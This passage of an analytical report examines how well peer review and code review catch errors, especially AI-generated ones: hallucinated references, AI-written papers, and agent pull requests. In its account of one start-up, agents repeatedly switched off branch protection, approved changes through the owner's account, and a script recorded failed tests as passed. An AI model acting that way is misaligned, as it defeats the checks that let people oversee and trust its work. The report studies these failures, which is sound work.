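COBPeer users classified 6.39 of the nine items correctly, against 5.03 for usual review. Most items were adequately reported, so a reviewer who raised no concerns would have scored 5.46, more than usual review did. The journals' reviewers raised concerns about 19% of the inadequately reported items and 20% of the adequately reported ones, so their concerns did not help to tell the two apart. COBPeer users flagged 84% of the inadequately reported items, but also 37% of the adequately reported ones.

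| Nine items in each of 119 manuscripts | COBPeer users | Usual review |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequately reported items flagged (of 421) | 352 | 80 |
| Adequately reported items flagged by mistake (of 650) | 241 | 131 |
| Average items classified correctly, of nine | 6.39 | 5.03 |

The tool worked best where the question had a definite answer. For trial registration, its users caught 89% of the gaps and wrongly flagged 5% of the adequate manuscripts. For harms, they caught 97% of the gaps but also wrongly flagged 92% of the adequate manuscripts, so an editor would have learned very little from their answers.

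The comparison favours the tool in that its users had a single task and knew they were in a study, while the journals' reviewers had many tasks and nobody had prompted them to check these items. This difference is also the most likely reason for the gap in performance. The study measured missing information, but a completely reported trial can still be wrong. The study also does not show that using the tool improves papers. In the two checklist trials that Bruce and colleagues combined, the final manuscripts were 0.19 standard deviations better, with a confidence interval from −0.22 to 0.61, which is compatible with no effect or a fairly large one.

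### Why reviewers miss errors

Editors and reviewers don't always agree on what a review should do. Del Mar and Hoffmann cite a survey about reviewing trials in which more than 200 reviewers put assessing the risk of bias, and checking that the conclusions fit the results, among their most important tasks. The 171 editors ranked these much lower and mostly wanted to know whether the reviewer recommended publication and whether the topic was important. Giving reviewers several tasks at once may also make their reviews worse, since *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that people can judge each criterion less well when they judge several together.

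Reviewers also have little time to recalculate anything. Those in the *BMJ* training trial, including those who had received training, spent an average of a little under two hours on a paper. That time has to cover reading the paper, understanding it, forming an opinion and writing the report.

Reviewers also have to trust the authors about whatever is not in the manuscript. Without the data and code, a reviewer cannot see that someone sorted one column of a spreadsheet and not the others, or that a script dropped a tenth of the patients. These planted-error studies don't measure how often reviewers catch such mistakes, because the planted errors were visible in the text. The catch rate is probably far lower unless the mistake produces an implausible number. But trust and missing materials don't explain every missed error. Two-thirds of Baxt's reviewers failed to notice that the results did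 not support the conclusions, though they had everything they needed to see it.

Journals usually ask more than one person to review a paper, but extra reviewers help less when they mostly find the same errors. If every reviewer had an independent 29% chance of finding each of nine errors, three reviewers would together find 5.8 of them on average. Suppose instead that each reviewer has a 66% chance of finding each of three obvious errors and a 10% chance of finding each of six subtle ones. One reviewer still finds 2.6 errors on average, but three together find only 4.5. Reviewers may also each assume that somebody else is checking the statistics or the references. Usual review still did poorly in the COBPeer study when the journals' reviewers were pooled, whereas adding a statistician, who knew exactly what to check, did improve papers.

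Good writing may also hide errors, but there is little direct evidence for this. None of these planted-error studies ran the experiment that would settle the question, which is to compare a fluent version of a paper with a clumsy version containing the same errors. The closest experiments are about how people judge reviews. Xi and colleagues cite Goldberg and colleagues (2025), who found that people evaluating reviews can pay too much attention to style and too little to substance. At ICML 2026, Kim and colleagues randomly assigned reviewers to a policy that allowed limited help from LLMs or one that banned it. Reviews under the first policy were 5.5% to 7% longer, and area chairs rated them 0.08 points higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. The extra length explained part of the difference in ratings. Such a small effect on ratings of reviews is weak evidence that polished writing helps papers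 with false results get published.

### Are there enough reviewers?

Researchers accept review invitations about half as often as they did in 2018, but journals send about twice as many and so get about the same number of reviews. As Achim points out, reviewing capacity depends on how many people journals can ask as well as on how often those people accept. According to NISO, the pool of reviewers in the submission system behind this comparison has grown by 54% since 2018. Editors now have to send 4.5 invitations for each one that a researcher accepts, which adds to their work.

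Submissions to ICML rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026, and the conference now requires qualified authors to review. Submissions to CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, rose from 3,182 to 6,730 over the same period. Recruiting reviewers was getting harder well before LLMs. Achim cites a study of six journals in ecology and evolution in which the share of invitations that led to a completed review fell from about 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015.

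Overload probably makes reviewing worse, but it can't be the main reason reviewers miss so many errors. The medical studies date from 1998 to 2008, when journals had far fewer submissions, and reviewers were already missing about two-thirds of the major errors. Reducing workloads to the levels of that time would at best get reviewers back to catching about a third of them.

### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

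Nobody knows how closely planted errors match the mistakes authors make themselves. Litvak (2026), who planted errors in psychology papers to test AI reviewers, says in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* that this is true of his own set. Planted errors could be easier to find, which *Beyond Imitation* (2026) offers as a possible reason why review systems did well on one set of synthetic errors. An inserted error may clash with the surrounding text, which was written without it, while an author's own mistake can run consistently from the methods to the conclusions. Planted errors can also be unusually dense. Few papers have nine major errors, and a reviewer who has found three of them has little reason to look for the rest.

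Evidence from unaltered papers suggests that the planted-error studies don't understate reviewers' ability. The gaps in the COBPeer manuscripts were not planted, and usual review flagged 19% of them. Omissions may be especially hard to notice because the reader has to think of what is missing. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers, reports that human reviewers detected 30% to 33% of critical flaws across three venues. This is close to the *BMJ* result, but the match may be a coincidence because the figure depends on who decides what counts as a flaw. A catch rate of about a third is a reasonable estimate for serious, visible errors of method in medical papers, but a guess for anything else.

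### What else review is for

The points that good reviewers raise are usually correct. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), expert scientists assessed reviews of papers in *Nature* and its sister journals, and judged 92.3% of the points from the top-rated human reviewers correct. Even a report that the editor should believe can miss most of a paper's errors.

*The present and future of peer review* (Aczel et al., 2025) notes that reviewing also helps scientists keep up with their field, teaches junior researchers to evaluate work and brings a field closer to shared standards. Review can have these benefits even when reviewers miss many errors. The report that NISO summarises concludes that peer review is still working, though unevenly and under growing strain.

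Reviewers are not very consistent at judging whether work is important, though another defence of peer review is that no checklist can make that judgment. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS had two independent committees review a tenth of the submissions, and the results implied that a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted. A later analysis found that the process had been bad at identifying good papers but good at identifying poor ones, which matters more for keeping out faulty work.

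The strongest argument for review is probably that it improves papers even when it doesn't stop them, and the statistician trials support this. But authors can only fix problems that somebody points out. A *BMJ* test paper would still have had six major errors if its authors had corrected every one that an average reviewer reported.

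## What unchecked AI output has passed peer review?

Unless a study planted the errors itself, finding what reviewers missed usually means redoing the work. But anyone can look up a reference to see whether it exists, so most of the evidence on unchecked AI output in accepted papers concerns invented references.

### References that do not exist

GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection tools, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025. Its software searched the web and academic databases for each reference, and an employee examined every reference it flagged. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues) lists 100 false references in 53 papers. Each paper had at least three reviewers. Some of the references are obviously false, with authors called John Doe and Jane Smith, or an identifier that ends in XXXX. GPTZero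 profits from concern about such errors, and its chief executive says that ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, has hired it to screen submissions. But the list gives each reference in full, so readers can check it.

Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted the 100 references by their most obvious fault.

| Main fault | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wholly invented | 66 | An article on avatars by "John Smith and Jane Doe", with a DOI that doesn't exist |
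| Real and false details mixed | 27 | A real paper on reasoning with two authors missing, one added and the wrong conference |
| Another paper's identifier | 4 | A paper on few-shot learning whose preprint number leads to unrelated work |
| Unfilled template | 2 | A driving benchmark by "Firstname Lastname and Others" |
| Plausible title, no such work | 1 | A 2023 article on interpretability credited to "Nanda, N." |

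A working link to the wrong paper may be the hardest of these faults to notice, because a reviewer who clicks on it finds a real article. Ansari's finding that all 100 references combine several faults means little, because the coding procedure gave every reference both a primary and a secondary category. Ansari also did the coding alone. Most of the affected papers had only one or two false references, but one had 13.

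Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, audited accepted papers from NeurIPS, ICLR, ICML and USENIX Security, a leading computer-security conference. They counted a reference as hallucinated only if the work doesn't exist or the author list is substantially wrong. A wrong year, a variant spelling of a name or a preprint that has since appeared in a journal did not count. Their tool, RefChecker, looks for each reference in several bibliographic databases and searches the web for those it cannot resolve. Russinovich explains in *RefChecker* that when the search finds a likelier source than the first database match, the tool checks the reference against that source before classifying the problem as an ordinary error or a hallucination.

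Usually less than 1% of references failed this test, but about one in twenty of the 2025 papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security had at least two that failed. Both can be true because each paper has many references. For example, if 100 papers have 50 references each and 0.5% of the references fail, that is 25 failures, enough for twelve papers to have two each. Rates rose at several of the conferences after ChatGPT was released in late 2022. Some award-winning papers also had references that were likely hallucinated.

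GPTZero's list covers only 1.1% of the NeurIPS papers the company scanned, far below one in twenty. The company says it found hundreds of false references and published 100 that it had confirmed, so its figure is probably too low. Russinovich and colleagues count "likely" hallucinations, so their figure could be too high. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested RefChecker and four similar tools on documents that contained hallucinated references. The tools often gave useful warnings, but their results were inconsistent, partly because software misreads reference lists and the databases they rely on have gaps.

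In 2026, just before publication, ACL, the main conference in computational linguistics, checked the references in the final versions of accepted papers. Software flagged suspicious references, and senior organisers investigated every flag. According to the chairs' statement, ACL (2026) found more than 100 papers that cited non-existent literature and rejected them all. The preface to the ACL (2026) proceedings gives 2,296 accepted papers, so the affected share would be at least 4%, unless some of the rejected papers were meant for Findings, the companion volume, which would lower it. Reviewers had already caught non-existent references in many other submissions, which led to desk rejections.

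### Old errors and new ones

Authors were garbling references long before LLMs, so a faulty reference does not by itself point to AI. In *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026) therefore compared the same four high-performance computing conferences in 2021 and 2025. They looked for references whose title does not exist at the cited location, ignoring misspellings and small omissions. They found none in 2021 and 38 in 2025, spread across 13 of 353 papers. Some of the 38 were reworded titles of real papers, and others matched nothing. They also found 46 references with mostly wrong authors in 2025, and none in 2021. Ordinary carelessness can't easily explain the change, because authors were presumably careless in 2021 too.

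Bienz and colleagues accept that nobody can prove an LLM produced a particular reference. All four conferences required authors to disclose their use of AI, and no paper disclosed using it for citations. In one paper, the link in a genuine reference carried a tag showing that it came from ChatGPT, but the authors had disclosed using AI only for help with grammar. One of the false references matched a title on ResearchGate, a site where anyone can post papers. That document had empty figures, and someone had uploaded it on the conference's submission deadline.

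Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found a similar rise at ACL and two related conferences, from 20 affected papers in 2024 to 275 in 2025. When they looked up the references by hand, they confirmed a false one in only 295 of the 2,950 papers their software had flagged. They also found that Google Scholar had an entry for a paper that does not exist. An author who cites papers without opening them could copy that entry without using AI.

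An audit without manual checks can greatly overstate how many references are invented. In *The 17% Gap*, İlter (2026) used software to check 5,514 references from 50 surveys of AI research and could not resolve 939 of them, or 17%. He presented this as a sign that AI tools were corrupting the literature. But by his own breakdown, 737 of the 939 were probably real papers whose details the software had garbled when extracting them from the PDF. Another 154 had broken DOIs, some of them cut short during extraction. Only 48 matched nothing, under 1% of all the references. The 17% rate also stayed flat over 16 months, as expected if it mostly reflected software errors. İlter has since retitled the paper *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) also found that most suspicious references were ordinary irregularities. After manual checks,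 30 invented references remained, in 14 papers from 2025 and 2026.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimate that there were 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025 across three preprint servers and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. They tried to match 111 million references from these collections to database records. Until late 2022, the share without a match was small and fairly steady. They attributed this share to formatting errors and gaps in the databases, and counted only the excess as hallucinated. By August 2025, the excess was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, a server for the social sciences, law and humanities.

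This method cannot identify individual false references, and part of the excess could have another cause, such as recent papers citing work that databases may not have indexed yet. But the excess was larger in manuscripts whose wording suggested heavy LLM use, and an indexing delay would not explain that as easily.

A more direct count of biomedical papers gives a much lower figure. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes an audit by Maxim Topaz and colleagues, published as a letter to *The Lancet*. They found a fabricated reference in one in 2,828 papers from 2023, one in 458 from 2025 and one in 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026. The average biomedical paper in Zhao and colleagues' sample has about 51 references, so an excess of 0.27% means about 14 false references per 100 papers, while Topaz's figures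 for 2025 imply about 0.3 per 100.

The gap probably comes mainly from what each team could check. Topaz's team verified 97.1 million of 126 million references, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). A commenter on the Retraction Watch article said that the team had left out references without a resolvable identifier, where one would expect to find most of the invented ones. Both audits show a steep rise from the middle of 2024, but the true level remains uncertain by a factor of tens.

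### How many do reviewers catch?

None of the audits of accepted papers gives a catch rate, because they leave out rejected papers. Zhao and colleagues came closer by comparing 2,241 preprints that had unmatched references with their published journal versions. They estimate that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained. If editors and reviewers removed all the others, they caught about 15% of the hallucinated references. That figure would be lower if authors corrected some themselves. But the comparison includes only preprints that were eventually published in a journal, so it misses any that journals rejected because of their references.

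Sakai and colleagues compared accepted papers with the minority of submissions whose authors agreed to make them public. In the reviewing round for ACL 2025, 30% of the public submissions had at least one reference that the software could not match, compared with 18% of accepted papers. Reviewers may therefore have rejected some papers because of their references, or they may have rejected them for other reasons. Most of the unmatched references turned out to be real.

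Asking reviewers to look for hallucinations is evidently not enough. In 2025, NeurIPS instructed its reviewers to flag them, but the reviewers still missed the 100 on GPTZero's list.

### What a false reference shows

In *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, Goldman (2026) quotes the NeurIPS board's reply to GPTZero. The board's main point was that incorrect references do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. An author might, for example, give an LLM a partial description of a real paper and ask for a formatted citation.

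A false reference shows that neither the authors nor the reviewers verified that entry, but the paper's experiment or proof may still be sound. How much it matters depends on whether the reference supports, for example, a passing remark in the introduction or a number that the whole analysis relies on. Topaz told Retraction Watch that 91% of the affected papers in his audit had only one or two fabricated references, and that he would correct such papers if the references were incidental. In another paper, 18 of the 30 references appeared to be fabricated. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of medical journals, argue that any paper with a hallucinated reference should be retracted, because authors take responsibility for the entire paper.

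A false reference gives some reason to suspect the rest of a paper. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 manuscripts that moderators had rejected from arXiv, a large preprint server. By August 2025, the rejected manuscripts had hallucinated references at 4.5 times the rate of accepted ones. The moderators do not systematically check references, so they were presumably reacting to other faults in the same manuscripts. This pattern is a tendency across thousands of papers, and a false reference is only weak evidence about any one paper.

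A reference list with no invented papers is not very reassuring either. Zhao and colleagues think citing real papers for claims they do not make is a more common problem than inventing references, and their method cannot detect it. As models improve, authors who paste in AI text without reading it will leave fewer traces, and invented references may disappear. Bienz and colleagues tried and failed to get ChatGPT 5 to fabricate a citation outright, though it still added wrong authors and invalid DOIs.

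### Papers that AI wrote

The AI Scientist, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI and university collaborators, proposes an idea, writes and runs the code, analyses the results and writes the paper. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, with the organisers' consent. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions were AI-generated but not which ones. One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance, and the other two fell short. The team withdrew the successful paper, as it had agreed beforehand. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, and specialised in negative results, which this paper reported.

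People chose among the papers but did not edit them. According to Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), they only supplied the broad topic and picked the three papers to submit. Lu and colleagues later reported that people also selected the most promising outputs at each stage, and that one criterion for submission was whether the code correctly implemented the idea and ran without errors. Few workshop reviewers would have checked that. So the experiment is good evidence that a fully AI-written paper can pass a lenient review, but weaker evidence that unchecked work can, because someone had already checked the code.

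The team also reviewed the three papers itself and judged that none was good enough for the main conference. It found some embarrassing citation errors, including one that credited a well-known type of neural network to Goodfellow in 2016 instead of Hochreiter and Schmidhuber in 1997.

Other companies reported similar results in 2025. Autoscience announced that its agent, Carl, had several papers accepted, as R&D World (2025) noted. Sakana AI, a competitor, describes what appears to be the same case. In its account, people wrote the related-work sections, polished the language and edited the citations. Reviewers on average recommended rejection, but the track was meant to be inclusive and accepted the papers anyway. Later that year Intology announced that the main ACL conference, a far more selective venue, had accepted a paper by its system Zochi on bypassing LLM safeguards. By the company's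 account, people made the figures, formatted the citations and made minor fixes.

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Joeran Beel and colleagues (2025) independently tested the first version of The AI Scientist without selecting its best results. They found that 42% of its experiments failed because of coding errors, and that others gave flawed or misleading results. The system presented established techniques as new ideas. Some manuscripts contained invented numbers, and some still had placeholder text where the conclusions belonged. Beel and colleagues compared the manuscripts to a rushed undergraduate paper in quality, though each cost only $6 to $15. No conference had accepted these papers, so they don't show what reviewers would let through.

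Those faults come from a 2024 system. Lu and colleagues ran The AI Scientist with models released up to mid-2025 and found that newer models produced better papers. But they measured quality with their own AI reviewer, which would have accepted 52% of the papers that ICLR rejected in 2025. In an earlier experiment at NeurIPS, the comparable figure for human reviewers was 17%. A rising score from such a lenient reviewer could reflect sounder experiments or just more convincing papers. Lu and colleagues still list incorrect implementations and experimental errors among the common failures, and both are hard to spot without the code and logs. For current systems, the formally checked proofs in mathematics are better evidence.

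Most questionable papers probably don't come from a fully automated system. *Explosion of formulaic research articles* (Suchak et al., 2025) examined papers that used NHANES, a public survey of Americans' health and nutrition, to link a single factor, such as a nutrient, to a single disease. The search found an average of four such papers a year from 2014 to 2021, and 190 in 2024 up to early October. Suchak and colleagues suspect that AI tools and paper mills caused the increase, but their main evidence is its timing, and they cannot tell which papers had AI help.

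These papers may have real references and working code and still report a false result. If researchers test hundreds of pairs of factors and diseases, some will appear to be linked by chance. When Suchak and colleagues corrected for this in 28 reported associations with depression, only 13 remained statistically significant. A reviewer who sees only one of those papers can't make that correction, because it depends on how many other pairs people have tested.

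## Does code review stop faulty AI-written code?

A pull request to a well-run software project usually goes through automated tests, which compare the program's results on chosen inputs with the expected results, and then needs a person's approval.

Code can pass its tests and still be wrong. Suppose a project has a function that finds the median of a list by sorting the numbers and returning the middle one. To make it faster, an LLM removes the sorting step. The new version is faster, and it passes the project's only tests because they use lists that are already in order (1, 2, 3 and 10, 20, 30, 40, 50). But given 9, 1, 5, it returns 1 instead of 5. A reviewer who reads the change may notice the missing step, and one who tries a few shuffled lists almost certainly will. A reviewer who approves the change only because the tests passed adds no further check.

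### What maintainers reject after the tests pass

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported how much human approval adds to automated tests. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source projects, in which automated tests decide whether a fix counts as correct. Coding agents, which are AI systems that edit files and run commands on their own, had written fixes for these issues, and all but 31 of the 296 fixes in METR's study had passed these tests. Four active maintainers from three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed the 296 fixes as pull requests. METR did not tell them who or what had written each one.

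Maintainers differ about what is good enough, so METR also gave them 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model whose fixes the maintainers would merge 34% of the time scores 50%. With this adjustment, the merge rate was on average 24 percentage points below the automated test score, compared with 35 points without it. Even with the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the tests.

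Some of the rejected fixes did not solve the problem or broke other code, but others worked and were merely verbose or ignored the project's conventions, so that gap does not measure how many fixes were faulty. The comparison also put the agents at a disadvantage because they had one attempt and could not respond to comments, whereas people usually revise their fixes during review. METR does not claim that agents are incapable of passing review. Volunteers with a backlog may let more through than these reviewers, who were attentive because METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly.

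The agents in the study are from mid-2024 to late 2025, and the benchmark is also dated. OpenAI said in February 2026 that models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training, and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct fixes. METR had checked 27 issues for wrongly rejected fixes and found one.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer benchmark designed to measure more directly whether a maintainer would merge an agent's change. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, which describes an early version, the grading combines tests hidden from the agent with a marking scheme that maintainers wrote. The scheme covers whether the change behaves correctly, breaks anything else, and follows the project's style and conventions. Cognition, the company behind the benchmark, released FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026. In Anthropic's comparison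 the following month, its own Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest, at 49.1%. This suggests that on hard issues even the strongest public model often writes changes that a maintainer would send back. The score can't be read as an update of METR's figure, because FrontierCode uses issues chosen for their difficulty and a marking scheme in place of a maintainer.

### When strangers send the code

Neither benchmark shows what maintainers do with the pull requests they actually receive. Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026) examined 1.2 million pull requests from 294 widely used projects between 2023 and 2025 in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*. (A DDoS attack disables a server by flooding it with requests.) They fitted a statistical model to the weekly figures for 2023 and 2024, projected it into 2025, and compared the projection with the actual 2025 figures.

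In 2025, projects received 6.8% more pull requests than projected, and the share they merged was 1.06% below the projection. The drop was much larger for people who contributed to a project only once. Projects merged their pull requests 18.18% less often than the model projected, a drop of about nine percentage points, from roughly a half to roughly two-fifths. By the same figures, one-time contributors sent only about one in eighteen of the pull requests, so their results barely affect the total.

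Afroz and colleagues did not observe who used AI and had no comparison group of projects that AI did not reach, so their estimates would include the effects of anything else that changed in 2025. When they reran the model as if the change had come in January 2024, they found no false effect for pull requests but did find one for issue reports. The estimates also fit together poorly. The share of pull requests merged fell 3.45% below projection among repeat contributors, so both groups fell by more than the total, although the mix of the two hardly changed. This is probably because each series had its own projection. The direction of the change for one-time contributors is therefore more believable than its exact size.

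Afroz and colleagues estimate that one-time contributors sent 5.84% more pull requests than projected and that projects merged them 18.18% less often. Together, these estimates imply that projects merged about 13% fewer of these contributions than the earlier trend predicted. Lax acceptance would have raised the number merged. The lower merge rate makes it unlikely that maintainers were accepting everything, but it doesn't show that the changes they merged were sound.

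Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests whose title or label marks them as slop, meaning low-value AI-generated material. They found 1,786 in 76 projects up to the end of July 2026. The number opened each month rose from 62 in January 2026 to 342 in May. Maintainers merged only 11 of the 1,786 (0.6%), and the median time to close an unmerged one was about six hours.

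A maintainer who labels a pull request as slop has usually already decided against it, and a faulty change that the maintainer misses never gets the label, so the 99% figure is not a catch rate. The total is a minimum because many projects close such pull requests without labelling them. Two projects, transformers and click, account for 42% of the total.

The reasons maintainers gave suggest that many of them did not test the code before closing the request. They gave no reason in 439 cases, cited a breach of the project's AI policy in 141, and said only that the change looked AI-generated in 117. They named an incorrect fix in 64 cases and a failed build in 42. Closing a request without testing the code saves time, but it must sometimes turn away a newcomer whose change was fine. Proper review takes longer, and *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations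 in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code.

The evidence is that maintainers of open-source projects mostly reject unwanted AI-written changes from strangers. The main harm is to the maintainers' time, and perhaps to honest newcomers, rather than to the code.

The best-known example is curl, a data transfer program that much other software relies on. For six years it ran a bug bounty, which paid people who reported security flaws. According to Afroz and colleagues, the share of reports that were valid fell from about one in six to one in twenty or thirty as AI-generated reports arrived, and seven reports once came in within 16 hours. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote in July 2025 that each report occupied three or four of the security team's seven members for between half an hour and three hours each. Even if each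 report takes three people only half an hour, the team spends 7.5 person-hours on invalid reports for every valid one when one in six is valid, and 28.5 when one in twenty is.

Curl ended its bounty in January 2026, after paying more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. Stenberg said the aim was to remove the incentive to send in badly researched reports. By April, he said there was less slop, but the team was getting a great many reports, a lot of them very good, which took hours of his day. The timing suggests that the bounty may have attracted people who sent in unchecked reports hoping to be paid. But AI systems also became much better at finding real flaws over the same months, so curl's experience doesn't show how much each factor contributed. The worthless reports took up the team's time but didn't get bad code into curl.

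### Changes that nobody else looks at

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by coding agents in fairly popular projects. Of these, 61% had no recorded review and 23% were reviewed only by other AI systems. A person visibly took part in reviewing the remaining 16%.

In projects with both agent-written and human-written pull requests, a person took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' changes and 30.8% of the human-written ones. Light review was common in open source before agents arrived. The true review rates may be higher, since a maintainer can read a change carefully and merge it without commenting. But some of the recorded participation was not review. About 26% of people's comments on the agents' changes in these projects were instructions to an AI agent, such as to fix an error, compared with under 2%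 of their comments on human-written changes.

*On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger difference when it separated pull requests by the kind of account that opened them.

| Who opened the pull request | Number merged | Share with no comment or review from another person |
|---|---|---|
| A person, with no sign of an AI agent | 140,042 | 19.8% |
| A person working with an AI agent | 19,263 | 79.0% |
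| An AI agent's own account | 4,751 | 1.7% |

The two studies have very different baselines. Gao and colleagues found that a fifth of merged human-written changes received no outside human feedback, while Duma and colleagues found that 69% of the human-written changes in their comparison received no human review. The studies used different samples and counted different things, so comparisons within each study are safer than comparisons between them.

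AI authorship alone can't explain the pattern in the table, because the agents' own accounts got the most outside attention. The pattern more likely depends on who can merge. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,262 changes in which agents tried to make software faster. When the agent had its own account, as with GitHub's Copilot, somebody else merged the change in every case where the record names the person. When the agent worked through its operator's account, the operator usually merged the change too, as in 81% of merged changes by OpenAI's Codex and 84% of those by Anthropic's Claude Code. Gao and colleagues, who did not analyse the causes, suggest instead that people may use agents for easy tasks.

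Operators often merge their own agent's work quickly. Of 306 such merges, 209 took less than an hour, and 97% of those had no written comment. In one of them, the owner of wavesurfer.js, a library that displays audio, merged a 19-line Codex fix four minutes after opening it. The fix was supposed to save the result of a slow calculation so that zooming would not repeat it. It compares the audio with a saved copy but never saves that copy, so the program still repeats the calculation every time it draws decoded audio. Timing the zoom before and after the change would probably have revealed the problem.

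People are equally lenient with their own handwritten code. In five projects that received many pull requests from both humans and AI agents, Qi and colleagues found that 80% of the human-written ones were merged, compared with 41% of the agents'. Counting only merges by someone other than the author, the figures were 35% for humans and 39% for agents. The higher overall rate for humans came mostly from authors merging their own work without anyone's approval.

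Many companies require someone other than the author to approve each code change. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) shows how an agent can satisfy that rule. Manji is the technical lead of Bashi AI, a London start-up that makes software for credit analysts, and his agents worked through his account on GitHub, the site that hosts the company's code. From 3 to 16 October 2026, people and agents merged 263 changes into the main version of the product. Every change had passed the required tests and had been approved from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them (27%), however, the only valid approval came from an agent using Manji's account, and 57 of those 71 changes also showed signs of an agent's work.

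Nobody can now tell how many of the 71 approved changes a person considered. Manji decided on some himself and had an agent pass on his decisions, and he left others to agents he had told to review critically. He kept no list of which were which, and GitHub records both kinds as ordinary approvals by him. In the weeks before 3 October, agents also repeatedly switched off the protection that enforced the rule for individual merges, and one script recorded four changes as having passed their tests when three had failed and the fourth had not started. The protection stayed on after that date. The study is an account of one small company by the person in charge, and it does not measure how many of the approved changes were faulty.

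The two engineers who reviewed most of the other changes said that review mattered when they tested a change against something outside the code, such as real data or extreme values. One engineer ran an agent's new test five times and it failed three times, although it had passed in the automated checks. Only reading the change, or approving it again after a routine update, added little. One of the two said that AI agents read the code line by line and drafted the review, while he checked their findings and made the decision.

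### What turned up after merging

Two studies looked for problems in AI-written changes after projects had merged them. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026) compared SonarQube's warnings on code from before and after the merge of each of 1,210 bug fixes by agents in Python projects. SonarQube is a static analyser, a program that looks for suspicious patterns in code without running it. It raised new warnings for 190 of the fixes, or about 16%.

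Of the 1,190 new warnings, 89% concerned code that is hard to maintain, such as code with repeated text or too many nested conditions. Only 48 concerned likely bugs, but SonarQube put 41 of those in its most serious class. The most common was calling a function with the wrong number of arguments, which can crash the program when that line runs. Cynthia and colleagues did not run the same analysis on human-written fixes, so the study can't show whether agents do worse. A warning also doesn't confirm a fault, and a fix with no warnings may still leave the original bug in place.

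A claim that a change makes a program faster is a good test of code review, because reviewers can't verify it by reading the code or running ordinary tests. Somebody has to time the old and new versions on the same task several times, since timings vary from run to run. Qi and colleagues picked 30 merged fixes that also changed the tests. They built the program from before and after each fix and ran the same operation on three sizes of input, with 12 runs of each version at each size. They counted a fix as successful if it made the largest task at least 5% faster, by more than chance variation could explain, and reached any specific figure that its description promised.

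Of the 30 fixes, 18 succeeded, three made the program faster but by less than promised, six made no meaningful difference, and three made it slower. In 14 of the 30, new tests generated for the changed lines revealed a change in behaviour that the description did not mention. In ten of those 14, the new version failed or gave a different result on an input that the function was meant to handle.

| What Qi and colleagues found in 30 merged fixes | Number |
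|---|---|
| Delivered the improvement | 18 |
| Faster, but by less than promised | 3 |
| No meaningful gain | 6 |
| Slower | 3 |
| Changed the program's behaviour without saying so (overlaps with the rows above) | 14 |

One of the behaviour changes closely resembles the invented median function. A fix to java-util, a library of Java tools, replaced a slow list search with a faster one that works only if the list is in ascending order. The new search could miss an entry if the entries had been added in descending order. The project later corrected this. Another fix changed a rate limiter, which stops users from sending too many requests. Once more than 1,024 users were active, the limiter let through a user it should have blocked.

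The tests that came with these fixes often would not have exposed a missing improvement. The tests passed on the old code in 17 of the 28 cases where Qi and colleagues could run them, so they would have passed with or without the fix. For example, a rejected change to a tool called rsbuild added a speed test that required a function to finish within 100 milliseconds. The old version already took only about 0.04 milliseconds, so the function could have become 2,000 times slower and still passed.

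Thirty fixes are too few to estimate a failure rate for AI-written code in general, and Qi and colleagues chose only fixes they could rebuild and time. They also did not compare these with human-written fixes. When they reran 23 fixes that projects had rejected, using a simpler procedure and a different standard for success, they confirmed the claimed improvement in only six. Maintainers had therefore rejected some fixes that worked along with many that did not. Because the methods differed, the two sets cannot be used to calculate how well maintainers tell good fixes from bad ones.

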